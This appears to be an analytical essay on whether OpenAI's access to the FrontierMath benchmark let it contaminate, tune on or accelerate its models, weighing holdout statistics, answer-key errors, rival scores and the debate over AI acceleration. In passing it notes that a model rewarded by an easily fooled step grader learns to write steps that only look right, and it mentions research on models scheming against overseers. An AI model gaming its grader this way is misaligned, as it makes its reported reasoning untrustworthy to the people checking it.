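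McAleese's denial covers much more than the promise not to train. If he was right, OpenAI did not train o3 on the problems or imitations of them, or tune it on the score. The denial also partly answers Gary Marcus, who had told Meyer's colleague Jeremy Kahn that OpenAI should disclose whether it had trained "directly or indirectly" on the material and whether it had used data augmentation, which means making new training examples by altering existing ones. But the denial rests on one employee's word, and nobody outside OpenAI has published a FrontierMath test of the December version of o3.

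The dates support him. OpenAI tested o3 on the version of FrontierMath dated 26 November 2024, 24 days before the broadcast. It may have received earlier batches of problems, and so had some of them for longer. Still, Epoch AI was writing and reviewing the problems that autumn, and OpenAI must have done much of o3's training by then.

The argument from dates gets weaker with every later model. OpenAI released GPT-5 more than eight months after it got the problems, and GPT-5.5 about 17 months after. Even the public o3 was a different model from the December one, and OpenAI released it three months after McAleese wrote.

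In December 2025 OpenAI described the abilities behind GPT-5.2's results as "not task-specific tricks, but broad, transferable reasoning skills". That could be true even if OpenAI had checked every training decision against FrontierMath, so the statement doesn't extend the 2025 denial.

In its GPT-6 Astra announcement, OpenAI reported a check for the effect of prior exposure on ExploitBench, a hacking test, but no such check for FrontierMath. OpenAI acknowledged concerns that exposure to old software vulnerabilities might have affected its ExploitBench results, so it built a new version of the test from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. Astra scored 100% on the original and 39% on the new version, though the newer vulnerabilities may also be harder to exploit.

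### What the held-out problems show

Epoch AI has published separate results for visible and held-out problems for at least three OpenAI models, all on v1. These are the figures, with the counts for GPT-5.4 Pro worked out from percentages:

| Model | Part of the benchmark | OpenAI has the solutions | Held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, two runs combined | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
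| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1-3 | 123 of 237 (52%) | 22 of 53 (42%) |

(Epoch AI had planned a holdout of 50 problems for the base set. By March 2026 Epoch AI listed OpenAI as having the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems, which leaves 53.)

In the GPT-5 Pro results that Epoch AI published in October 2025, five of the eight solved problems came from the held-out group. Contamination would produce the opposite pattern, but the sample is tiny. If access made no difference and the two groups were equally hard, an average of 3.3 of the eight would come from the held-out group, and five or more would come from it about 18% of the time, so the result is unremarkable.

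The same calculation shows that this test could have detected little. Among the eight solved problems, a split of seven visible to OpenAI and one not, or a more lopsided one, would happen by chance about 7% of the time, though many people would have called seven out of eight proof of cheating. Only eight out of eight, which has a probability below 1%, would have been hard to dismiss as chance.

GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 problems in one run, ten of which were held out. Epoch AI correctly concluded that there was "no evidence of over-fitting". But the gap between the held-out problems and the others is a little concerning, because a difference of this size, in either direction, has about a 3% probability if the two groups are equally hard. GPT-5.4 Pro showed nearly the same gap two months later, though this is not independent confirmation because both models worked on the same 48 problems.

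The most likely explanation, apart from luck, is that the 20 held-out problems are easier for AI. This would make the comparison less reassuring, since an easier holdout can hide contamination. Suppose GPT-5.2 Pro could solve only two of the 28 visible problems and had memorised the answers to three more. Its score would be the same, and it would still look better on the held-out group. Splitting a Google or Anthropic model's results in the same way would help test this explanation. If Gemini also did twice as well on the held-out problems, they are probably easier. Epoch AI's posts on the three OpenAI models don't include this comparison.

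GPT-5.2 Pro got 23 of the 28 visible Tier 4 problems wrong, and GPT-5.4 Pro got 21 wrong. A model that had memorised the solutions should have solved nearly all 28, regardless of how hard the held-out problems were. The Tier 4 results therefore practically rule out wholesale memorisation, but they can't rule out that a few solutions got into the training data.

On Tiers 1-3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on the held-out ones, which is the direction we would expect if it had been trained on those solutions. Epoch AI noted that the difference is not statistically significant. With only 53 held-out problems, the gap would have to be about 15 points to reach significance. The data are consistent with a true gap of between 25 points in favour of the visible problems and 5 points in favour of the held-out ones. If the model would have scored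 42% on both sets without access to the solutions, that access added about 8 points to its overall score of 50%. An effect that large would matter in a launch table, and the holdout can't exclude it.

Errors in the answer key make the base-set comparison even less certain. The 2026 audit found faults in 43% of the base-set problems, but Epoch AI's published totals don't show how many of the faulty problems were in the holdout. If the holdout had slightly more than its share of them, that alone could account for the gap.

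The holdout figures in the table all come from v1. On its results page for Tier 4 of v2, Epoch AI still notes that OpenAI has exclusive access to part of the benchmark, but gives no separate scores for the held-out part. The missing scores hardly matter for the strongest models. Epoch AI removed seven private Tier 4 problems in the correction, so at least 13 of the original 20 held-out problems remain. GPT-6.1 Sol solved all 41 private problems, including every held-out one.

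GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% also corresponds to 40 of all 41 problems, so the test must have included problems that OpenAI did not officially have. Epoch AI presumably supplied those problems or ran that part of the test, though OpenAI's announcement doesn't make this clear. By then Epoch AI's tests had sent the held-out problems to OpenAI's servers many times, and OpenAI could in principle have paid someone to solve them. But that would be deliberate cheating on a scale that nothing else in the record suggests.

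### Would a copied answer key have shown?

Errors in FrontierMath's v1 answer key could help reveal whether a model had memorised it. Where the key was wrong, v1 gave credit to a model that had memorised the key but not to one that worked out the right answer. After the correction, the model that had memorised the v1 key should have lost that credit.

This doesn't work for every repaired problem. Sometimes the original answer was right and Epoch AI only had to correct the wording of the question, so a memorised answer would still earn credit. Epoch AI's totals don't separate corrected answers from corrected questions.

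The rise in scores after the correction is weak evidence about memorisation. GPT-5.5 Pro solved 152 private problems in Tiers 1-3 on v1. Digital Applied's figure of 87.7% on v2 corresponds to about 250 of 285, a net gain of 98. OpenAI released the model in April 2026, before Epoch AI announced the errors, so it can't have trained the model on the corrected answers. A memorised answer from v1 would normally have earned its point on v1 already. The model therefore presumably earned most of the 98 extra points by solving the problems, with some help from luck and different test conditions.

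But a net gain of 98 could also be 118 points gained and 20 lost. The model might then have copied 20 wrong answers from the old key, and nobody could tell from the totals. Counting the problems a model got right on v1 and wrong on v2 would be more useful, and searching the old submissions for wrong answers that exactly match the old key would be better still. Most FrontierMath answers are long, so such a match would be very suspicious unless the model had made the same natural mistake as the problem's author. The published change log includes neither count, although Epoch AI should have the submissions from its own tests.

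The v1 scores provide an indirect check on whether models had learned the answers. Only about 57% of the base-set problems were sound, according to the audit, and the best v1 score was 52.4%. A model that knew the answer key could have scored well above 57%, because it would have gained points on the flawed problems too. Across 32 runs by Epoch AI, the share of problems that GPT-5 solved at least once was still below 50%. If the model had memorised many more answers, at least some of them should have appeared in that many attempts.

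Models have also given answers that differ from the intended one for good reasons. Several did so on the misprinted public problem that Epoch AI corrected in January 2026. If they had been repeating the author's answer, they would have given the intended one.

The reasoning behind some solutions also looks independent. After GPT-5.2 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem by Joel Hass, who works on low-dimensional topology and geometry, he suggested a harder version, and the model solved that too. Jay Pantone, who works in analytic combinatorics, found the models' solutions to his two problems valid, though they relied on numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. GPT-5.4 Pro seems to have used a preprint that another problem's author didn't know about. A model that had learned the authors' solutions would more likely have followed their methods. These are only a few cases, and Epoch AI didn't report whether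 OpenAI had the solutions to any of these problems.

### How companies without the answers did

If access to the solutions were very valuable, OpenAI should have kept a steady lead over companies that lacked it. Instead, the lead on Tier 4 changed hands several times:

| Period | OpenAI's result | Result from a company without access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro, 6 of 48 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, 5 of 48 |
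| December 2025 | GPT-5.2, 8 of 48 | Gemini 3 Pro, 9 of 48 |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 15 of 48 | Gemini 3 Pro, 9 of 48 |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 19 of 48 | Google's AI co-mathematician, 23 of 48 |
| Summer 2026 (v2) | GPT-5.6 Sol, 34 of 41 | Claude Fable 5, 36 of 41 |
| September 2026 (v2) | GPT-6.1 Sol, 41 of 41 | Claude Fable 5.1, 36 of 41 |

The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reported that Gemini 3 Pro held the record of 19% until GPT-5.2 Pro beat it in January. Gemini's score may be slightly too low because Epoch AI had trouble reaching the model through Google's service. It marked three Tier 4 problems and ten base-set problems as wrong after at least ten failed retries each.

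Companies without access normally receive the problem statements, but not the solutions, when Epoch AI tests their models. To guard against a leak, Epoch AI ran one model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek on another company's servers.

The strong results from Google and Anthropic show that a company can get a very high score without the answer key, but the key may still have helped OpenAI. In January 2026, Epoch AI repaired two faulty Tier 4 problems, and every model that received credit for either one came from OpenAI. That could be because OpenAI had the best models for those problems or because it had the solutions, and two problems are too few to tell which.

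The held-out problems are better evidence for that period. GPT-5.2 Pro solved ten of the 20 problems that OpenAI didn't have, more than the nine that Gemini 3 Pro solved in the whole tier. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 11 held-out problems, as many as the newer Claude Opus 4.7 solved among all 48. OpenAI's lead over these two rivals in early 2026 can't have come from memorised solutions, because its best models would have matched or beaten them even with no credit for the problems OpenAI could see.

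Other evidence comes from problems that had no known answer. Adamczewski and Bloom mention a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. The mathematician who announced it in July 2026 said that Claude Fable 5 had discovered it. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. Neither result could have come from memorising FrontierMath.

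### Was the score used as feedback?

Many critics thought tuning was the most likely practice. In an early 2025 comment on *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, the person who wrote the benchmark's Artin problem said OpenAI was likely "at least indirectly" hill-climbing on FrontierMath, but gave no inside evidence. The contractor meemi accepted McAleese's denial for o3 but still expected OpenAI to use the benchmark to guide later models.

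Part of OpenAI's defence makes this more plausible. McAleese argued that hard, uncontaminated benchmarks are incredibly valuable, which is a good reason for a company not to train on one. But they are valuable to a developer largely because they show whether a change to a model has worked, so the better OpenAI protects FrontierMath from contamination, the more useful the score becomes as feedback.

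A holdout set can't settle whether developers trained or tuned on FrontierMath. Suppose OpenAI keeps a new training method because it raises the model's score on the visible problems. If the method makes the model better at this sort of mathematics, its score on the held-out problems rises too, and no gap appears between the two scores.

Choosing between model versions by their scores on the visible problems creates a gap between visible and holdout scores only to the extent that the chosen version scored well by luck, and that effect is small. If OpenAI compared ten equally good versions on the 237 visible problems, each with a true level of 50%, and kept the highest scorer, its score would be too high by at most about 5 points on average. This is far below the 15-point gap that the base-set holdout could reliably detect. Many rounds of selection could add up to a larger gap, but they would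 also be more likely to produce real improvement.

OpenAI has reported FrontierMath scores for ChatGPT agent, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, in some cases for several versions of a model. The launch posts don't show whether it only tested finished models or also tuned on the benchmark, by testing intermediate versions and using the results to choose between them. Settling this would require knowing when OpenAI ran each test and what it decided next, and it hasn't published such a record for any model.

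Google and Anthropic can't get this kind of feedback as often or in as much detail. They can read the scores Epoch AI publishes and try to do better next time, but without the answer key they can't check hundreds of experimental versions in-house. Claude Fable 5's 88% on Tier 4 therefore shows that a high score requires neither rapid tuning on FrontierMath nor access to the solutions.

### Similar problems and extra effort

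A company could prepare for FrontierMath without access to its problems by paying mathematicians to write new ones with the same format and difficulty, then training a model on those. McAleese also denied that OpenAI did this for o1 and o3, when he ruled out data "inspired" by the benchmark. His denial doesn't cover ordinary mathematical training data that OpenAI would have bought anyway, and in practice the two kinds of data would be hard to tell apart.

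OpenAI trained the December version of o3 on most of the public training puzzles for ARC-AGI, a different benchmark. ARC Prize publishes those puzzles for that purpose, so this broke no rule, but it shows that OpenAI was willing to train a model on a benchmark's style of problem before a launch. OpenAI disclosed this training, and McAleese explicitly denied that the company had done the equivalent for FrontierMath.

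If a developer had trained heavily on imitation FrontierMath problems, its models should do much better on FrontierMath than on other mathematics of similar difficulty. In early 2025, o3-mini showed such a gap, solving 32% of FrontierMath but struggling with school competitions that require proofs. But training on any large collection of problems with answers that a program can check would have produced the same gap. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think showed the same pattern later that year, although Google had never had the solutions.

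The gap was smaller by mid-2026, when Howlett reported that the best model passed the First Proof test on six or seven of ten problems. GPT-6 Astra's 3% on the open Erdős conjectures does not suggest that its 98% on Tier 4 was fake, because problems that mathematicians have failed to solve for years should be far harder than problems whose authors already knew the answer.

OpenAI has given reasons other than benchmark scores for investing in mathematics. The Chinese edition of its December 2025 post on science and mathematics described mathematical reasoning as a foundation for reliable scientific and technical work. The post argued that it helps a model follow many steps of logic, keep quantities consistent and avoid small errors that build up in simulations, statistics and forecasts. That is a sensible reason to invest in mathematics, but it doesn't rule out that OpenAI also wanted a higher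 FrontierMath score.

OpenAI's results fit an emphasis on mathematics. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 170 in mathematics, 166 overall, and 164 in software on Epoch AI's index. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall, at 164, but higher than Astra in software. The difference could come from a deliberate focus on mathematics at OpenAI, from training methods that happen to suit mathematics, or from Anthropic's stronger interest in programming.

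Even evidence that a developer deliberately worked to improve a model's mathematics would not show that FrontierMath was the reason. Showing that would require evidence such as an internal target or a staff member's account of how the company set its priorities. The GPT-6 Astra announcement mentions "targeted training for professional environments", meaning office work, but doesn't describe how OpenAI trained the model in mathematics or mention whether anyone had a FrontierMath score to reach.

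By October 2026 OpenAI had a more prestigious way to show its progress in mathematics than FrontierMath scores. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it released a broad range of new results from an internal model, after consulting an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study on how to publish them. GPT-6.1 Sol had scored 100% on Tier 4 a week earlier, so FrontierMath's hardest tier can no longer have been much of a reason to invest in mathematics.

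## How could a hard benchmark speed up AI development?

Machine-learning research is "all about trying a bunch of stuff and seeing what works", as one commenter on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* put it, and a benchmark can help developers improve a model by showing them what works. In January 2025 several people on LessWrong argued that FrontierMath had helped OpenAI in this way, which could be true even if OpenAI hadn't trained on the problems.

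The fullest version appears in *All of plex's Comments + Replies*, the LessWrong page of a user called plex who writes mostly about the dangers of AI. Set out as premises and a conclusion, it goes roughly like this:

1. Reliable tests that are hard enough for the best models are scarce.
2. Developers make faster progress on what they can measure.
3. FrontierMath gave OpenAI such a test, and OpenAI could run it whenever it liked.
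4. So OpenAI's models became more capable sooner than they otherwise would have.

According to plex, this was harmful because it brought dangerous systems closer. A reader who doesn't share that worry could accept all four steps of the argument and welcome the result.

### Why a test is harder to get than training data

A commenter in meemi's thread asked what the issue was if OpenAI already had "a vast sea of hard problems" to train on. Another user, plex, replied that high-quality, very difficult benchmarks are much scarcer than training data and matter more for progress.

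Test problems have to meet stricter standards than training problems. A test problem has to be new to the model, correct, and hard enough that the best models often fail it, while a training problem can still teach a model something if it is widely known, a little too easy or slightly wrong. Epoch AI took a lot of care over FrontierMath, but 42% of the problems still had some kind of error.

Hard benchmarks also become too easy as models improve. According to Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos scored 80% on a test of keeping track of many threads at once, where earlier scores were below 40%. The host of Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* says that most benchmarks now last only months and that hard ones cost millions of dollars to build. Tom Adamczewski, who builds benchmarks at Epoch AI, thought that if all existing benchmarks were saturated, being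 the only team with an unsaturated one would be hugely valuable.

### Six scores a year or six hundred

The second and third premises depend on when a developer gets its scores. In plex's view, testing the final model only shows a developer how far it has got, while testing many small models and checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training) "helps you get further faster".

Suppose a company releases six models a year and Epoch AI tests each one. The company gets six scores, each for a model it has already finished. A five-point gain over the previous score may be the combined effect of a hundred changes, some of which made the model worse.

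Now suppose the company has the problems and the answers. Each month its researchers try ten changes to the training method, train a version of the model with each, and test five checkpoints of every version. That gives them 50 scores a month, or 600 a year. They know which change each score tests, and they get the score while they can still drop that change.

The scores also have to be precise enough to guide a decision. Epoch AI's 32 runs of GPT-5 suggest that the number of problems solved in a run typically differs from the average by roughly 4. GPT-5 solved 85 of the 290 problems in an average run and 101 at least once in two runs, a gain of 16. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a second attempt raises the chance of at least one success by p(1 − p), which is also the variance of a single attempt. Added up over all the problems, the gain of 16 is therefore the variance of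 a whole run's total, and the standard deviation is √16, or 4 problems.

When researchers run two versions of a model once each on the same problems, chance shifts the difference between their scores by about 5.7 problems, or 2 percentage points. They could easily miss a real improvement of 2 points. If they average 16 runs of each version, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent, the noise falls to half a point and they can see the improvement clearly.

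Repeated runs cost money. Running 250 problems 16 times, at up to 100,000 tokens per attempt, uses up to 400 million tokens, about a fourteenth of what OpenAI used in its high-compute ARC-AGI run. Doing this for all 50 checkpoints would take up to 20 billion tokens a month, so a company would probably repeat runs only when a decision is close.

FrontierMath was at first too hard to measure modest improvements in small models, which weakens part of the argument that it speeds up AI development. plex thought the vast majority of the speedup came from using small models to test improvements in architecture, the basic design of the network. A small model that solves 1% of FrontierMath gets about three problems right per run. If a better architecture raises its score by a tenth, it solves an average of 0.3 more problems per run, and that difference might not show up even over 16 runs. The same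 relative improvement in GPT-5 adds eight or nine problems.

The best models of November 2024 scored 2% on FrontierMath, so a small experimental model would have scored close to zero. But in January 2025, o3-mini, a small model by OpenAI's standards, scored at least 11%. FrontierMath was probably more useful for improving models that could already reason at length than for comparing new designs on a small scale.

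Errors in the problems probably did little harm at first to the feedback developers got from the benchmark. But by spring 2026 the best models had solved most of the error-free problems, and from then on developers could hardly have used the uncorrected test to tell whether a change had made a model better or worse.

A commenter in meemi's thread pointed out that, without a copy of the problems, OpenAI could still have occasionally sent its answers to Epoch AI for grading, but not often enough to use the test in many experiments. The commenter on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* who described research as trying things similarly thought that a private benchmark that Epoch AI applied only to new releases would have been fine, but that one OpenAI could run at any time was "plausibly fairly helpful" for making better systems faster.

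Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often it ran the test during development. The third premise is only that OpenAI could run it then, and the contract confirms this.

### Solutions as a check on graders

OpenAI also got the solutions. A commenter in meemi's thread suggested that these could be used to test graders that judge a model's reasoning step by step, which a list of final answers isn't useful for.

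A developer can use such a grader, called a process reward model, in two ways. During training, the grader can reward the model for good steps as well as for a correct final answer. When the finished model works on a problem, it can explore several continuations and follow the one the grader scores highest. Both methods fail if the grader is easy to fool, because the model then learns to write steps that only look right.

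A developer who has only final answers can check only whether a grader scores attempts higher when they end in the right number. A written solution lets the developer check how the grader judges individual steps. In the matrix problem about S₅, for example, the solution depends on there being seven kinds of irreducible piece. If an attempt lists only six and the grader marks that step as correct, the developer has found a specific fault in the grader.

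Another commenter asked Epoch AI whether OpenAI had received full write-ups or just the final results. The five public sample problems come with complete arguments, so OpenAI probably had arguments for most of the other problems too.

A sceptic replied to *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* that OpenAI could set aside part of its training problems for this purpose. Someone answered that this wouldn't work as well, but didn't explain why. One plausible reason is that hard problems with trustworthy written solutions are rare in training data, and a grader tested on easy steps may still fail on hard ones.

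### A public number and a warning sign

A benchmark can also attract effort from companies that have never seen its problems. plex called FrontierMath an "unusually important number-goes-up" for developers to optimise. Google had no copy of the answers, but it reported its record Tier 4 score in the abstract of its AI co-mathematician paper.

Keeping a benchmark secret does little to prevent this. In Epoch AI's podcast, Greg Burnham said that when a model improves on a hidden benchmark, it's hard to know whether someone at the company had simply bought a training environment (a set of automatically marked practice tasks) that was very similar. Companies across the industry can tell from a famous benchmark what kind of practice tasks to buy.

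meemi used the public number to argue that OpenAI had wanted more than publicity. The marketing value of a high score, meemi reasoned, would be about the same whoever owned the problems, so ownership must be worth something for guiding development. That is a fair point but slightly too strong. Owning the problems let OpenAI test o3 privately and announce the result on a day of its choosing, which is worth a lot in marketing.

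Companies could also have done without the public score more easily than the private test. They already competed on the AIME and the International Mathematical Olympiad. Google had its olympiad solutions submitted anonymously and marked by the same judges as the students', which gave it a credible result to advertise without FrontierMath.

OpenAI's access particularly upset contributors who wanted the benchmark score to serve as a warning. plex thought some of them had probably hoped to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, by building "bright line warning signs". The critics said OpenAI had instead received a tool for crossing that line sooner.

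Nobody in the discussion knew how many contributors had seen the work this way. 7vik, a LessWrong user who had helped with meemi's original post, acknowledged that Epoch AI presented FrontierMath as a test of the limits of AI and not as a safety project. But 7vik thought a number of contributors cared about safety and would have refused to contribute if they had known about OpenAI's exclusive access. In *All of meemi's Comments + Replies*, meemi agreed that some of the roughly 100 mathematicians would definitely have declined.

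The mathematician who drafted a resignation email but never sent it concluded from the affair that benchmarks were "super impactful". They studied how AI systems tend to behave, so they began to think about benchmarks for behaviour. If developers improve what they can measure, a good test of honesty or obedience might speed up progress on safety in the same way.

### Could OpenAI have made its own test?

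The most damaging objection is that OpenAI could have had a similar test anyway. The sceptic who proposed setting aside training problems also suggested that OpenAI could hire mathematicians directly, and asked how much longer that would have taken. The reply was "Not much", provided that the mathematicians were as willing to work for OpenAI.

FrontierMath was certainly cheap enough to copy. In a comment that appears on meemi's page, the user Flying buttress used Epoch AI's job advertisements to put the total cost at between $400,000 and $2 million. The estimate allows about $100,000 for a project leader on a seven-month contract and assumes around 1,000 problems. OpenAI had ordered only 300, so the same method gives roughly half as much:

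| Estimate | Fee per problem | Full-time contractors, for three months | Overhead | Cost of 1,000 problems | Cost of 300 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $300 | None | None | $0.4 million | $0.2 million |
| Medium | $500 | 10 | 30% | $0.9 million | $0.4 million |
| High | $1,000 | 60 | 50% | $2.2 million | $1.1 million |

The sceptic estimated that OpenAI spent about $400,000 on the ARC-AGI puzzles. OpenAI might have had to pay more for mathematics problems than a nonprofit does, but a company willing to spend that much on one result could easily have bought several hundred, even at twice Epoch AI's rates. OpenAI has also built at least one large benchmark itself, GDPval, which tests office work. Adamczewski guessed on Epoch AI's podcast that it had cost millions.

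Time is a better measure of the advantage than money. By meemi's estimate, work on the benchmark began around September 2024, and by late November it had 180 problems. The project leader had a seven-month contract. A company starting from nothing might therefore have needed three to seven months, somewhat longer than the sceptic implied. More money could shorten this by paying more mathematicians to write problems at the same time, but people would still need time to find good ideas and review the results.

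Getting a benchmark four months sooner can speed up model development by at most four months. If OpenAI had received its hard problems four months later, its researchers would have kept finding improvements with older, easier tests, only less efficiently. Nobody has measured the gain, but it could well have been a matter of weeks, or close to zero if OpenAI had other hard problems that it never disclosed.

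In a separate comment, plex guessed that Anthropic's existence had brought advanced AI forward by zero to eight months. A benchmark of a few hundred mathematics problems should have had a far smaller effect than a company that builds some of the world's best models.

The charge therefore rests mainly on its first premise. Developers do improve what they can measure, and OpenAI had a copy of the test. Free hard tests were scarce in late 2024, but a company with money and a few months to spare could get one with some inconvenience. The objection is weaker against the complaint that contributors were misled, because mathematicians who would have refused had a right to choose even if OpenAI could have hired other people.

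### Is public knowledge worth some acceleration?

In meemi's thread, the commenter who explained how OpenAI might use the solutions guessed that FrontierMath's benefit in informing the world about AI's abilities outweighed the harm from acceleration, but could imagine changing their mind fairly easily. plex put less than 15% on the view that a better understanding of what was coming justified the lost time, partly because Epoch AI, in plex's opinion, avoided talking about the risks in public. plex expected that people would then see the scores without the explanation they needed to act on them.

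The commenter cared less about when very capable AI arrives than about takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If takeoff takes ten years, governments can react during it, even if it starts a little early. If it takes a few months, an extra month of preparation may not help much. The commenter was unsure how FrontierMath would affect takeoff speed. plex agreed that takeoff speed mattered more and expected FrontierMath to affect it much less than the start date, but thought the start date still mattered enough for the benchmark's harms to outweigh its benefits.

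Safety researchers had weighed the same trade-off before FrontierMath existed. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, planned to fund better measurements of language models' real-world abilities. Ajeya Cotra, who ran the programme, expected this to bring superhuman AI closer. In *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* (2023), she described two ways this could happen. Results might attract investment by showing commercial uses, and researchers might use the measurements to improve their designs and training methods. She still thought the benefits were greater, because measurements could convince people that powerful AI was near and make it possible to set rules that took effect when models reached certain abilities.

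Cotra was worried about the unilateralist's curse. When any one of many people can go ahead with a project alone, the most optimistic person decides, and the project may happen even if most of the others think it harmful. So she asked 47 senior people who had worked full-time for years on existential risk from AI, choosing them from universities, AI companies, policy groups and different schools of thought. Thirty replied, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Their overall views were as follows:

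| View of the funding programme | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Leaning positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Leaning negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had been opposed, 25 of the 47 would still have been in favour. But respondents were more hesitant than the table shows. Only 16 of the 30 had a positive first instinct, and 11 felt torn. Cotra had also stated her own opinion in the invitation, which may have influenced some of them, although 25 of the 30 rated their views on the subject as largely independent.

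Some of the doubts apply directly to FrontierMath. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, answered "no idea". He saw a good chance that evaluations would create a false sense of security, and he didn't think anyone had a workable plan for responding if a test revealed dangerous abilities. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, leaned positive, but his answer depended on what was funded. He thought a $5 million project to train a leading model on many game environments would be bad, but projects that adapted existing models for less than about $1 million were probably good.

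Cotra's respondents were judging whether to measure AI at all. They weren't asked whether one developer should own the test and hold most of the answers, and a person could support measuring AI but oppose that arrangement. The critics were worried about the feedback OpenAI could get by testing unfinished models, whereas the public learns from the scores of finished ones.

A developer can supply the computing power for a test without seeing the answers, as Google did in the blind test of its AI co-mathematician. This weakens one defence of giving OpenAI access, which was that Epoch AI might not be able to afford to get the best performance out of a model. According to the same sceptic, the $400,000 OpenAI supposedly spent on ARC-AGI would have paid two or three researchers at Epoch AI.

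Someone would still have to pay for the problems under such an arrangement. One commenter in meemi's thread suspected that Epoch AI wouldn't have been working on the benchmark without OpenAI's money.

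## How did Epoch AI answer the critics, and did its later benchmarks follow suit?

In June 2025 Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, accepted that its work might speed up AI and called this a side effect of informing the public. He also promised better terms for future benchmarks. Epoch AI has since released two collections of unsolved mathematics problems, whose terms can be compared with what he promised.

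### Sevilla's statement

In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), Sevilla described the organization as a nonprofit whose mission is to improve society's understanding of where AI is heading. He argued that, by default, a few people who work closely with the technology hold most of the information about it, and everyone else gets a limited and delayed view. He didn't expect to agree with every decision that Epoch AI's work would inform, but he thought people would decide better on average if they knew more.

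Epoch AI collects data, builds benchmarks, tests models and does paid research for companies and governments. Sevilla listed five questions it asks before taking on a client: whether the project will deepen its understanding of AI, whether the client makes important decisions about AI, whether the results will be public, whether Epoch AI can learn from the client, and whether the price is good. He aimed to charge at least as much as industry consultants, to avoid accidentally subsidising a client's work. None of the questions is about whether a project would make AI more capable.

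He addressed that in a separate passage on why Epoch AI is not an AI development company. He conceded that many of its projects "may help advance the state of the art in artificial intelligence", including FrontierMath, studies of what could limit the growth of AI models, and research on scaling laws, which predict how models improve with more data and computing power. But he said progress in AI was not the goal. Epoch AI's staff disagreed about whether advancing AI would benefit society, and the organisation was "decidedly neutral on this question". It would continue with projects that advance AI, or slow it down, "as long as their primary purpose is to advance the public understanding of AI".

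Sevilla thought FrontierMath had succeeded because it had become a popular measure of what AI can do. He admitted that OpenAI's exclusive access had reduced confidence in the scores of OpenAI's own models, and that Epoch AI had disclosed OpenAI's funding only to contributors who explicitly asked. He promised that Epoch AI would keep ownership of future benchmarks and give AI companies equitable access, either by publishing the benchmarks or by selling access to any company. He also promised that Epoch AI would tell all contributors who was paying and clearly name the funders when it released a benchmark.

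In a comment on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects, Jaime Sevilla wrote that Epoch AI planned to keep creating benchmarks with OpenAI and other labs.

### Personal views and the Mechanize departure

In 2025 Sevilla wrote publicly that, on balance, he favoured developing AI faster because people would get the benefits sooner. He put the chance that AI would turn out badly for humans overall at 15%. He wasn't very concerned about a violent AI takeover, and worried more about concentration of power and people gradually losing control of their affairs. One of his reasons for wanting faster development was personal, since getting an AI-driven boom in ten years rather than twenty might make a big difference to some of his older relatives. He would refuse to wait a century even if that cut the risk from 15% to 1%, because almost everyone he knew would be dead by then.

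This angered people who had assumed that Epoch AI existed to make AI safer. Sevilla replied that he was speaking for himself and that his colleagues held a range of views. He said he had co-founded Epoch AI to gather evidence about AI and its risks, and had become more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. He added that people with very different opinions used Epoch AI's work, and that *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario about the dangers of rapid progress, drew on it.

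The argument had started over departures from Epoch AI. According to Sevilla, Tamay Besiroglu, who had apologised to FrontierMath's contributors in January, left with three other employees to found Mechanize. It planned to build simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data that would allow "the full automation of the economy". Critics saw staff of a research nonprofit going straight into the business of making AI more capable.

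Sevilla answered that Epoch AI is not a company incubator and that people leave it to do different things. Another co-founder, Marius Hobbhahn, had left to create Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that studies, among other things, whether models scheme against the people in charge of them. Epoch AI might negotiate a fair price with departing staff who wanted to make money from work they had done there.

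Mechanize is weak evidence about FrontierMath, because OpenAI got its copy of the problems in 2024 under a contract and could do the same things with them whatever Besiroglu did next. The staff's opinions matter more for the future, because the staff decide whether a project's main purpose is public understanding. A director who thinks faster AI is good on balance has less reason to look hard for ways a project might speed it up, although nothing in the record shows that Sevilla overlooked any for this reason.

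### What the answer leaves standing

The acceleration charge is that OpenAI's copy of FrontierMath helped it build better models sooner. Sevilla did not dispute this, but he rebutted a different accusation, that Epoch AI had intended to speed up AI. His account of the motive is believable because Epoch AI had kept the right to test any model and had already published a score for o3 that was awkward for its sponsor.

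But a good motive doesn't reduce a benchmark's side effects. *FrontierMath: Another dangerous tool to advanced AI*, a mathematician's blog post, makes this objection. It mentions Epoch AI's aim of understanding AI but still calls the benchmark extremely dangerous, because it gives developers an attractive target. The post also accuses the contributors of enjoying abstract problems without taking responsibility for how others would use them. The mathematician wants a ban on all AI development and sees no social benefit in organisations like Epoch AI. Few of the other critics would say the same, but the objection about motives and side effects doesn't depend on those views.

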